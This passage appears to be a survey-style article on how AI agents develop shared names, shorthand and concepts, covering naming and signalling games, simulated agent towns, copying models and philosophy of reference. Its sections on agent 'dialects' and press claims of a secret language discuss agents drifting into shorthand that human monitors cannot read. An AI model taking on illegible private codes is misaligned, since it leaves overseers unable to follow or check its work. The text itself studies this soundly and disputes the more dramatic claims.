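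It is harder to tell from logs why agents adopt a name. An agent that works beside the agent that coined a name sees it more often, but also has more reason to mention the thing it refers to. Short names may spread because they are short, or because agents give short names to things they expect to mention often.

The names that spread through a whole town within hours mostly belonged to tools and proposals. In *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), an agent could build a tool and propose it to the town, and once the town had voted to register it, any agent could call it by name. Agents built 50 tools this way, and 29 of them were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. Adoption was high, but the naming game doesn't quite describe it, because an agent that wants a registered tool has to type the registered name, so no other name can compete.

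Some names lasted. About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April 2026 or later.

### Six objects with nothing to tell them apart

Researchers also can't tell from logs whether a shared name was arbitrary. If every agent calls a weather station "the weather station", each may have chosen the obvious name independently. Price and colleagues therefore ran follow-up experiments in which no name was obvious. Populations of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although the agents had no information about colour.

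The researchers then repeated the game with 20 new populations and found strong agreement, but not consensus. Over the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same population agreed on an object's name 63% of the time. In a group of ten, that is about the rate if eight agents share a word and the other two don't, since those eight make up 28 of the 45 possible pairs.

For agents from different populations, the figure was 16%. Featureless objects have no natural counterparts in another population, so the researchers paired objects in whatever way produced the most agreement. This pairing would have found far more matches if every population had used the same few colour words and only attached them to different objects, so the words themselves must have differed a good deal.

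These conventions pass the test that Flint and colleagues' large populations failed, because separate runs ended differently. The agents had a reason to use matching words, since they were playing a guessing game, but they introduced the words themselves.

### Sixteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of AI agents resemble exams lasting minutes or hours. Their company, Emergence, built simulated towns that run for weeks. The agents hold roles, earn and spend a currency, vote, and amend a constitution, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

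In September 2026, Emergence reported on eight of these worlds, each with about ten agents. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. In one world, the agents began calling independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, they warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning roughly that their actions were on record. SmarterArticles reports that this phrase was used more than 5,000 times.

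The press coverage was more dramatic than the evidence. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reported that up to half of all messages in some worlds were indecipherable, and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) gave a similar figure. Half is the upper end of the range. Baronchelli, in a September 2026 post that reuses the title of his 2006 paper, points out that nobody has shown that these agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon without a clear referent. Outsiders may fail to decode the jargon because the agents never agreed on its meaning themselves.

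Emergence ran each world only once, which is enough to show that such expressions can arise, but not how often they do or why one world produced more of them than another. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, relays one such comparison, in which agents used less slang and jargon when different models shared a world. Mixing models may have caused the difference, or it may have been chance.

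Agents built on different models can still develop shared names. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle new Korean words, put one agent from each of four models in a group. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of the 31 names that became shared. The agent that proposed the winning name had spoken first in only eight sessions, whereas in the minimal game an agent invents a name because it happens to speak first. The standard for a shared name was low, since only two agents had to give the same label in an interview at the end.

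Baronchelli also cautions that the Emergence report does not demonstrate the sharp transition of the 2006 model. The 2006 result concerns how the transition sharpens as populations grow, and the report could hardly have shown this because its worlds were all small and about the same size. It is also unclear whether the report is independent of the December study, whose eight towns had ten agents each as well and may well be the same worlds.

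### Shorter messages when time is short

Agents in OpenAI evaluations in July 2026 also developed shared shorthand for coordinating their work. GlossoGen, an open-source platform, lets researchers control the pressure that produces such shorthand, which makes it easier to study.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026) describes a task in which a Veyru, an imaginary cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill. A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine is with the patient and has to report the symptoms to a doctor and carry out the doctor's instructions. The Veyru gets worse while they talk, so if the same pair does this repeatedly, abbreviations soon save more time than they take to establish. In another task on the same platform, a spot-the-differences game, the researchers report that agents under pressure developed a language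 of their own.

"Language" may be too strong a word for some of what this pressure produces. Suppose the stranger starts by writing "the top face is flashing blue" and after a few rescues writes only "TB". Anyone who has read the earlier messages can expand "TB" into the original sentence, so the code is abbreviated English. It would be more like a new language if the agents combined such codes by their own rules, or used them for distinctions that English has no ready words for.

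The difference hardly matters to somebody who opens the log at the twentieth rescue, because they can't read "TB" either way. Schmidt Sciences worries that people will be unable to monitor such agents, trace how they reached an answer, or take over from one of them halfway through a job. But if the agents are abbreviating English, a reader can look up the abbreviations in the early messages, provided that somebody keeps them.

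In 2017, Facebook researchers found that two negotiating bots began to diverge from human language when each learned from the other. Baronchelli recounts that the researchers then kept one bot fixed as a model trained on human dialogue, which suggests one way to limit the drift.

### How much is just copying?

A simpler explanation is that agents copy one another without negotiating. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied notes that agents left on shared pages in mid-2026, under 1,201 usernames. Each agent worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything could pass from one agent to the next only through the pages.

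The researchers picked 17 cases in which two forms competed for the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. They then compared what each agent wrote with what was already on the page. If a share ρ of the earlier uses took form A, the chance that the agent also wrote A was about

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A out of habit when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B out of habit when the page shows only A. If both were zero, agents would write A and B in exact proportion to how often they saw each one. The last column of the table assumes that the two habits are equally strong.

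| Kind of wording | Example | μ_A + μ_B | Chance of following a page that shows only one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the pages | "R4" or "#4" | 0.09 | 96% |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.23 | 89% |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.28 | 86% |

Agents followed the page most closely for coined names. A model already tends to write numbers with or without commas, but it is unlikely to produce a coined name it has never seen.

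Under proportional copying, unlike in the naming game, a form's lead does not tend to grow. When 80% of the uses on a page take one form and habits are weak, the next agent writes that form a little under 80% of the time. Proportional copying is therefore closer to the voter model than to the minimal naming game.

Individual pages still became fairly uniform, because the second agent to write on a page saw only what the first had written. Different pages started with different names, so usage varied from page to page. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. A simulation based on the copying rule gave a gap of 15 points.

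De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population. This is much easier than using committed agents to overturn an established convention, because newcomers with no memory have no earlier name to replace.

The evidence for copying is good, though some of it is weaker than it looks. The researchers also simulated newcomers building usernames by copying pieces of recent names and inventing a new piece 7% of the time. The simulation produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 in the record, and used the most popular piece 477 times, compared with 432. But the researchers chose the 7% rate to match those two numbers, so only the rest of the distribution tests the model.

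Agents can also resemble each other without copying. "OECD" became a common part of usernames on 20 June, and De Marzo and colleagues write that the only thing that set such popular terms apart was that somebody had used them first. But some of the agents' questions came from the OECD, so a new batch of those questions could also have made the term common. The record shows what each agent could see, but not what it read.

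Exposure matters to how names spread in both the copying models and the December study. Copying alone doesn't explain why the names that spread fastest in the towns belonged to tools and proposals, because the copying models don't account for usefulness. They also leave out what names refer to. An agent in these models reproduces "R4" because it is on the page, whether or not it knows what "R4" stands for, so even a very popular name is weak evidence that its users mean the same thing by it.

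### Familiar words, unfamiliar referents

Many of these names are ordinary English, which makes them easy to misread. Downes quotes an agent in one of the simulated towns describing "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This sounds like nonsense, but if "cold hands" are independent reviewers, it presumably describes a paper that went through three reviews and improved with each.

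People who have looked into an expression can still disagree about what it means. Baronchelli takes "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent's past actions would count against it. SmarterArticles takes it to mean that the record will be consulted and that reputations build up, which would include good ones. An agent with a spotless record could gain from the ledger only on the second reading. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, says more generally that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them.

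People are more likely to misunderstand a label when it makes immediate sense. In one of the towns that Price and colleagues studied, agents used "clean null" for a claim that had been properly tested and shown no effect, which a scientist might guess. One agent then built a grading tool that gave CLEAN_NULL as a result code, and from then on the label also depended on what the tool counted as a proper test. Someone reading the log could understand both words and still not know which claims would get the code.

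## Does agreement on a label imply agreement on what it refers to?

Agreement on a label does not imply agreement on what it refers to, because agents can misread each other's labels just as people can. These mismatches matter less when a short dictionary can repair them, but some are beyond the repair of any dictionary.

### Six perfect codes for three things

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), introduced a game in which signals start out with no meaning. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) describes the rules. Chance picks one of several states of the world. A sender sees the state and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act. Both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not.

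Suppose one help desk agent reads each message and passes a single word to a second agent, which files the message based on that word. There are three kinds of message and three words. Six possible codes give each kind its own word, and the second agent files every message correctly if both agents use the same one of these codes.

| Code | Emergency | Ordinary request | Junk mail | Words used as people use them |
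|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent | routine | spam | 3 |
| 2 | urgent | spam | routine | 1 |
| 3 | routine | urgent | spam | 1 |
| 4 | spam | routine | urgent | 1 |
| 5 | routine | spam | urgent | 0 |
| 6 | spam | urgent | routine | 0 |

Three things can be given three different labels in six ways, and all six codes earn full marks. With K things and K labels there are K! perfect codes (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a population that settles on one at random matches a given human code with probability 1/K!. That is 1 in 6 for three things and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. Spare labels make a match even less likely. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* gives the number of perfect codes as m!/(m − n)! for m signals and n states, which is 720 for three things and ten labels.

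The 1/K! figure assumes that every code is equally likely, which suits invented words much better than English ones. A language model trained on many uses of "urgent" will rarely use it to label junk mail.

### Swapped labels and different boundaries

People could still work with agents that had settled on code 5, but they would need a dictionary with three entries. Two examples would be enough to write it, because the third word must then refer to the one remaining kind of message. In general, K − 1 examples identify a code with K words.

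A dictionary doesn't help if the agents group tickets differently. Suppose two agents sort tickets into "outage" and "other". Agent 1 writes "outage" when the customer can't use the service, and agent 2 writes it when the company's servers are down.

| Ticket | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers down, customer can't log in | outage | outage |
| Servers down, page won't load | outage | outage |
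| Question about an invoice | other | other |
| Request to change plan | other | other |
| New: customer's own internet connection is broken | outage | other |

These agents agree on the first four tickets but disagree on the fifth, and no relabelling can make them agree on all five. With two words, the only options are to keep agent 2's labels or to swap them. Keeping them leaves the mismatch on the fifth ticket, and swapping them creates a mismatch on each of the other four. Relabelling fails because it renames whole groups of tickets and can't move a single ticket from one group to another.

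More examples help, but slowly. If there are ten kinds of ticket that neither agent has seen, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to apply the label to them that fit its past use. Each new kind that the agents compare rules out half of the remaining ways.

### Populations that get stuck with one signal for two things

Boundaries can also differ because a population uses one signal where people would use two. Signalling theorists call this pooling, and it can happen even when there are enough signals for each meaning to have its own.

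Disagreement about what a signal refers to is unlikely to be a problem when there are two equally likely states. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a simple way of learning a code. The sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. They draw balls to decide what to do, and after a success each adds another ball of the colour just drawn. The pair provably reaches a perfect code with probability 1. In *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018), small groups of people also quickly developed conventions for what signals meant.

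With three states, labels can fail to distinguish between them. Suppose every sender says "alert" for both emergencies and ordinary requests, while half say "junk" for junk mail and half say "spam". Receivers file both words as junk mail, but half of them treat "alert" as an emergency and half as an ordinary request. They are right about all the junk mail and half of everything else, or two-thirds of messages overall.

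The obvious fix is to keep "junk" for junk mail and use "spam" for ordinary requests. But a sender who tries this alone is right only half the time, because receivers still take "spam" to mean junk mail. A receiver who tries it alone also drops to half. The change helps only when both sides make it, so the population keeps using the words as before.

Huttegger and colleagues simulated very large populations in which strategies spread in proportion to how well they did. About 4.7% of random starting points led to this kind of partial pooling. Skyrms had written in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but he wrote "I was wrong" in a later chapter, *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*.

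Smaller populations did worse. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a perfect or nearly perfect code, with and without mutation. With mutation, agents occasionally switch to a random strategy.

| Senders (and as many receivers) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |

Mutation helps populations escape partial pooling but makes communication less reliable. At the 5% rate, even the good codes worked only about 90% of the time. In the largest populations, 1% mutation made hardly any difference, possibly because the runs were too short. The mathematical analysis found that at this rate the tendency to move away from partial pooling is very weak.

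Pooling is a greater risk when one state is much more common than the other. If 90% of messages are ordinary requests, a receiver who ignores the signals and treats everything as an ordinary request is right 90% of the time, while one who starts listening when most senders still signal at random is right only 50% of the time. Skyrms reports that a little mutation restores signalling as long as the more common of two states has a probability below about 0.78. High stakes can also help, since ignoring a warning about a predator is a bad strategy however rare predators are.

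These rates apply to agents that copy successful strategies, so they don't predict how often language models will pool. The trap doesn't depend on copying, though, because it only requires that each side would lose by changing alone. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) found in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* that when mutations are rare, efficient codes win in the long run but the language still drifts. A dictionary of the agents' labels could therefore go out of date even though the agents still communicate equally well.

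### Quine's rabbit

Two speakers who agree on every case might still refer to different things. Quine's linguist hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and has to work out what the word refers to. *What Is It That You Don't Understand? (2026)* lists some of the candidates, including the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers and its whole head. He can rule out the head by waiting for a rabbit with its head down a hole. But however many rabbits he watches, he can't rule out an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because these are present exactly when a rabbit is.

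1. Speakers would say yes to "gavagai?" in the same situations on each of these readings, so pointing and asking can't separate them.
2. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes for a whole rabbit and no for rabbit parts.
3. To ask this, he needs the local word for "same". If that word actually means "belongs to the same animal as", the answer is yes for parts as well.
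4. Two translations of the whole language can therefore fit everything its speakers say and do, yet give "gavagai" different referents.

Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation. He thought a one-word response to a rabbit does not yet refer to an object. According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate (2024)*, he thought reference also required words such as pronouns and quantifiers ("every", "some").

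A company could tolerate this kind of mismatch, because two agents would sort every ticket the same way if their referents differed only as rabbits differ from attached rabbit parts.

### Putnam's cherries

Hilary Putnam argued that settling whether each sentence in a language is true would not settle what its words refer to. Tim Button's summary in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* uses cats and cherries as its example, but a single cat is enough to show the steps of the argument.

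1. Start with the ordinary reading of English, on which "Felix" refers to a certain cat and "Felix is asleep" is true.
2. On paper, swap the objects in the world one for one, in any way at all. Felix, for example, changes places with a cherry.
3. Let each name refer to whatever has taken its usual referent's place. "Felix" now refers to the cherry.
4. Let each description apply to whatever has taken the place of the things it usually describes. "Is asleep" now applies to the cherry, because it used to apply to Felix.
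5. "Felix is asleep" is still true. Every other true sentence also stays true, and every false one stays false.

With n objects, there are n! ways to do this, just as there are K! codes in Lewis's game. Every one of them is consistent with the same list of true sentences, no matter how long the list is.

One objection is that someone who asks for the cat and gets a cherry will notice. Putnam replied to such objections that any account of how words connect to things is "just more theory", meaning more sentences that the same swap can reinterpret. He was arguing against the view that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false, and he did not conclude that words refer to nothing in particular.

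Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that Putnam confuses a constraint on reference with a description of that constraint. If reference depends on causes, "Felix" must actually have the right causal connection to its referent. It isn't enough that the sentence "'Felix' has the right causal connection to its referent" is true under some interpretation. This seems right, and it means that what agents do with a label can be evidence of its referent in a way that more text alone can't.

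### Are some referents more natural than others?

Lewis proposed that some classes are better candidates for reference than others because they reflect real similarities in nature. Silver things form a better class than metal things, and metal things a better one than green things. "Grue" things rank lower still. (In one version of the definition, a thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not.) But even grue things form a far better class than most, since the members of most possible classes have nothing in common.

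The correct reading of a language is then the one that best balances giving its words natural referents against making what its speakers say true. This rules out a reading that scrambles cats and cherries, because such a reading needs very unnatural classes. But it doesn't solve the rabbit problem, since rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts seem hardly less natural than rabbits, as Lewis concedes in a footnote.

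It also offers little help with labels such as "outage" and "urgent", because people draw the boundaries of these labels to suit their purposes. Nothing in nature makes "the customer can't use the service" a better definition of "outage" than "the servers are down". An agent would have to learn people's purposes to draw the boundaries in the same place.

### Words with a history

Others hold that a word's history determines what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has heard only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though Gödel fits Luke's description. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of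 the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything, because their marks would have no such history.

A language model also gets its words from texts with such a history. If it belongs to the community of English speakers in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano, even if it has little contact with the world outside its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it belongs to that community. They note that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also argued, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that a model's words refer, but thought the standard theories were too centred on humans to explain why.

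The main objection is that models may lack the necessary intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* points out that Saul Kripke, a founder of this approach, held that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as those they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a child's intention to speak like everyone else is hardly explicit either, and that models may be capable of something similar.

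Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, go further and deny that intentions decide which word a speaker has used. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, and so use the word "bat" without intending to. The example is convincing about slips of the tongue, but it doesn't refute Kripke, whose condition applies when a speaker learns a word. The person who says "bat" by mistake presumably learned both words in the ordinary way.

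If the historical view is right, models that use English words refer to what English speakers refer to, and so agree with one another as well. But they can still apply those words wrongly. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches by "beech", and is wrong when they point to an elm and call it a beech. Similarly, an agent that calls every message in capital letters "urgent" might be using the word with its English meaning and misapplying it. The staff would find the same tickets at the top of the queue as they would if the agent used "urgent" to mean "in capital letters".

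### Words that agents coin

A word that agents invent has no history of human use to settle what it refers to. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably no one had used it for him in the training text.

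Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could still determine what the name refers to. These could be the intentions of the model's creators, the people who trained it with feedback, the prompt's author or the reader, but they find difficulties with each. A randomly generated prompt, for instance, could have led to the same story without anyone intending anything by it. They consider the reader the most promising option, but a reader can also understand a sentence formed in sand by chance by the wind, and that sentence has no meaning of its own. They suggest, as a simpler explanation, that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This conclusion depends on a disputed theory that a system has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

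Stone and Stojnić's account covers coined words more directly. On their view, two uses are of the same word if they trace back to the same coining. "Racket" the noise and "racket" the sports equipment have different origins, so they are different words with the same spelling. By this standard, the agents coined a new expression when they named independent reviewers "cold hands", so English usage doesn't guarantee what the expression refers to.

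The new history may give a label a referent, but only if something fixed that referent near the beginning. The facts about Marion Starlight point to one man. An agent that copies "R4" from a page might refer to the fourth round of a task without knowing it, much as Luke refers to Peano. In De Nobili and colleagues' game, the prompt mentioned no object, so the chain of uses doesn't lead back to one. And if two agents independently start using the same string for different things, later agents may use the same spelling for different words.

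### Scoring the label or scoring the act

A match in the minimal naming game or the letter game doesn't show that two agents mean the same thing by a label, because the score depends only on the labels. In Lewis's signalling game, the score depends on the state and the act, so a sender and receiver who attach different things to a signal lose points. Suppose two agents use the same three words, and each assigns them at random to the same three things. If both say "ba", they match in the naming game whatever each means by it, but in a signalling game they would succeed only a third of the time on average. The naming game score also doesn't reveal pooling, where agents use one label for different things. Two agents that both use "alert" for emergencies and ordinary requests match perfectly.

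The naming game produces something close to a convention in Lewis's sense, which requires that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform and prefers to conform if they do. But a language's convention must govern when people say things as well as which words they use, since, as Lewis observes, someone who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but breaking its convention. The naming game has no rule about when to say things, so success in it can't show whether the agents share a referent, or which one.

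Scoring what agents do in response to a label is better evidence, though a perfect score doesn't guarantee that they share a code. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks (2022)* describes stable groups that combine two complementary codes. One type of agent might say "ba" for danger but hear it as food, while the other says "ba" for food and hears it as danger. Exchanges between the two types always succeed, while those within a type always fail. If the network connects only agents of different types, nobody detects the mismatch.

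The acts that follow from a label must also differ wherever the concepts behind it might differ. The disagreement in the earlier table stays hidden if "outage" only moves a ticket up the queue, but if it sends an engineer to the servers, the disagreement will show the first time a customer has a broken home connection.

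## What happens when agents must form the concepts as well as the words?

Agents that have to form their own concepts usually learn to communicate well, but their concepts become only about as similar as communication requires. In the minimal naming game, every agent starts with the same list of objects. In other language games, agents start with measurements or images, and each has to work out for itself which differences to name. Agents cannot inspect each other's internal representations. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) explains that each agent perceives the scene through its own sensors and builds its own representation of it.

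### What the Talking Heads learned from pointing

In Steels's Talking Heads experiment of the late 1990s, each agent measured the figures on the whiteboard along several scales, such as horizontal position, height on the board, size and brightness. At first it made no distinctions on any scale. When it couldn't tell the chosen figure from the others, it divided a scale in half, and later it divided the halves again where needed. "Left" was then the half of the horizontal scale with the lower values.

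The speaker looked for a category that fitted only the chosen figure, and said its best word for that category. If the hearer didn't know the word, the speaker pointed to the figure, but the hearer still had to guess which of its own categories the word stood for.

Suppose a speaker uses "wabo" for the figure on the left.

| Scene | The figure the speaker means is | Meanings of "wabo" that still fit |
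|---|---|---|
| 1 | leftmost, highest and largest | left, high, large |
| 2 | leftmost and highest | left, high |
| 3 | leftmost only | left |

After the first scene, one hearer may take "wabo" to mean "left" and another "high". Both will aim their cameras at the correct figure in the second scene, so the word can survive with different meanings in different agents. In the third scene, the hearer that took it to mean "high" picks the wrong figure, lowers its score for that meaning, and tries one that fits.

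Varied scenes quickly narrow down what a word means. If a hearer starts with ten wrong meanings, and each would pick out the right figure by chance in a third of scenes, then on average 10/3ⁿ of them remain after n scenes. That is 0.4 after three scenes and 0.04 after five. But this assumes that the properties vary independently. If large figures always stood on the left, the hearer could never tell whether a word meant "left" or "large", and the agents would have no reason to notice the ambiguity.

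*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which five agents named five unfamiliar visual objects. They coined many words, most of which disappeared. Two agents had their first success only in round 35, but after 200 rounds the population had one word for each object. With five fixed objects, though, agents can succeed even if they base the same word on different features, as the first two hearers of "wabo" did.

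### Private categories under shared words

Colours have no natural boundaries, so agents that name them must also decide where one colour ends and the next begins. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto modelled this with the category game in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories* (2008). In the game, a shade is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its wavelength. Every agent starts with a single unnamed category that covers the whole range. *Aging in language dynamics* (2011) and *A fast no-rejection algorithm for the Category Game* (2010) give the rules.

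1. A speaker and a hearer see the same two shades. Only the speaker knows which one is the topic.
2. If both shades fall into one of the speaker's categories, the speaker splits that category halfway between them. Each half keeps the old words and gains a new one.
3. The speaker says its preferred word for the topic's category.
4. The hearer looks for a category of its own that has this word and contains one of the shades, and it picks that shade. If it has no such category, the game fails.
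5. After a success, both agents delete all other words for the topic's category. After a failure, the hearer learns which shade was the topic and adds the word to the category that contains it.

Agents with different experiences form different boundaries. An agent that has to separate 0.30 from 0.50 puts a boundary at 0.40, while one that has to separate 0.20 from 0.70 puts it at 0.45. Each agent's categories are private, and no rule makes agents match them.

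According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013), the population goes through two phases. In the first phase, the agents keep splitting categories and coining words. Competing words multiply and then die out, much as in the naming game, until about one word remains for each private category. In the second phase, words spread to neighbouring categories and merge them.

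The mismatched boundaries help explain this spread. Suppose agent A's boundary is at 0.40, agent B's is at 0.45, and both say "ba" below their boundary and "ku" above it. The topic is 0.42 and the other shade is 0.10. A says "ku", but both shades lie in B's "ba" category, so the game fails and B adds "ku" to that category. If B later succeeds with "ku" there, it deletes "ba". B then uses "ku" on both sides of 0.45, although it can still tell 0.43 from 0.47.

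The two private categories are now part of one shared category, the range of shades that agents call by the same word. People similarly call two leaves "green" even when they see that the colours differ. Agents can therefore agree closely on where "ku" applies while dividing the shades it covers quite differently.

The number of shared categories stays small. In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (2009), populations of 10 to 1,000 agents ended up with roughly 10 to 30 shared categories, even when there was room for 10,000 private ones. This count does not measure how closely the categories match human colour terms.

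So few words are enough because two random shades rarely share one. With L shared categories of equal width, both shades fall into the same category with probability 1/L, and the hearer then guesses correctly half the time. The success rate is therefore about 1 − 1/(2L), which is 95% with 10 categories and 97.5% with 20. More precise words would help the agents little unless their scenes often contain similar shades. The number of words falls further if the simulation runs for much longer.

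### Networks that could talk about noise

The category game stores every boundary as a number that a researcher can read. Neural networks trained on photographs also form distinctions, but nobody can read these directly, and successful communication turned out to be an unreliable indicator of what they are.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a referential game in which one network saw two photographs and sent a symbol for one of them, and a second network had to choose the right photograph. They examined how each network represented the images internally. Two networks may encode the same image in entirely different numbers, so the useful comparison is whether photographs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

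The networks played the game almost perfectly, but their representations did not capture what the photographs showed. Two pictures of the same kind of object did not reliably have similar representations. The networks could also play the game with images of random noise, which contain no objects. A symbol for "lighter at the top", for example, would work equally well for a dog and for a patch of noise.

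The internal representations are the stronger evidence that the networks ignored objects, because they came from the photographs and still didn't reflect the objects in them. Success on noise doesn't prove this by itself, since a person could also describe one patch of noise as the lighter one. The two networks had apparently adapted to each other without forming the concepts a person would use.

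A later study, *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, compared agents' representations with each other and with the input images. It confirmed that the language in such games does not appear to encode human-like visual concepts.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also tried a task closer to human conversation. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one agent had a fruit, the other had tools, and they had to choose a suitable tool. The agents exchanged real information about the objects, but although both could speak and listen, they developed several idiolects, or personal languages, instead of a common one.

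Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, added a reason for agents to copy each other's symbols. Their agents also speak and listen, and a speaker refers to one item in a scene with a single symbol. After each game, the listener adjusts its network in two ways. It becomes more likely to pick the right item when it hears that symbol, and more likely to use the same symbol itself in that scene. The second adjustment has a fifth of the weight of the first. The researchers chose this weighting as the best trade-off between communicating successfully and using the same symbols.

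The method worked in large populations and on several sets of images, including colours, faces and everyday scenes. Toquebiau and colleagues measured common usage, the chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene, on scenes the agents had not trained on. Languages with more common usage were easier to learn. High common usage on new scenes is better evidence of a shared concept than a match in the letter game, but it doesn't identify the concept, since agents that all respond to brightness would also score highly.

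### When agents already see alike

For the faces and everyday scenes, Toquebiau and colleagues first passed the images through DINOv2, a network already trained to turn images into numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. Vera used the same network to find out how much agents rely on such pretrained perception.

The DINOv2 network stayed fixed. To learn one of Carroll's nonsense words, an agent averaged the network's outputs for a few example images. It then named a new image with the word whose average was closest to that image's output. Some words covered one category, such as frogs or ships, and others covered two. The table shows the results when agents learned three words at a time from five examples each.

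| What each word covers | New images named correctly |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two categories that look similar | 85% |
| Two categories that look moderately different | 65% |
| Two categories that look very different | 53% |
| Random guessing | about 33% |

Vera describes the accuracy for very different categories as approaching chance, but 53% is well above the chance level of 33%, so the agents learned something even there. Agents that remembered every example separately did about equally badly on the mixed categories, so averaging doesn't explain the decline.

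The next experiment tested the effects of looks and meaning separately. Vera chose 100 pairs of categories and measured how far apart the members of each pair were in DINOv2 and in WordNet, a database that arranges words by what kind of thing they name. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs that looked similar and 82% for pairs that didn't, while similarity in meaning made little difference. Agents with this kind of perception can therefore learn one word for two unrelated things that look alike more easily than one word for two related things that look different.

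That gap of 6 percentage points is much smaller than the drop from 85% to 53% in the first experiment. Vera attributes the smaller gap to a narrower range of distances, but this can't be the whole explanation. Vera found that accuracy falls by about 2 points for every 0.1 of distance, so a drop of 32 points would need a difference in distance of 1.5, but the similar and dissimilar pairs differed by only about 0.2 on average.

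The competing words probably matter too. In the first experiment, all three words covered two categories. If one word covers frogs and trucks and another covers cats and cars, a new truck resembles examples of both. In the second experiment, the two competing words covered one category each, and words like that are the easiest to learn. So a mixed concept may be hard to learn mainly when the competing words also mix the same groups.

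Agents were also better at choosing a word for an image than at choosing an image for a word. When they had to pick the image that matched a single-category word from ten candidates, with lookalikes as the wrong answers, they succeeded less than half the time.

Vera then gave several agents separate examples and let them learn from each other's labels. They all chose the same word for 97.8% of images, compared with 93.3% when they got no feedback from each other. So most of the agreement came from shared perception, much as language models can agree because they share training. Feedback also hardly changed the agents' concepts, shrinking the average distance between their versions of a word by only about 0.0015.

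Vera acknowledges that agreement was already too high for feedback to improve it much, and suggests repeating the test with harder words. The fixed network also limited what could change. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that most such studies use fixed, pre-trained vision. It instead varies the agents' visual processing to see how perception and language affect each other.

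### Sharing words across different sensors

Agents with different sensors can't rely on perceiving things the same way. In October 2026, researchers in Brussels and Namur published a large study of agents that invent their own words for what their sensors measure. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin reported on it in *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* ("AI agents can spontaneously form a vocabulary", 2026). The agents developed shared vocabularies on 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wines, NASA's data on planets around other stars, and pictures of birds and faces.

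Zhang gives no success rates. *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratories, reports tests of what appears to be an earlier version of the method on three datasets. Ten agents played a million games, each about a scene with three to ten items.

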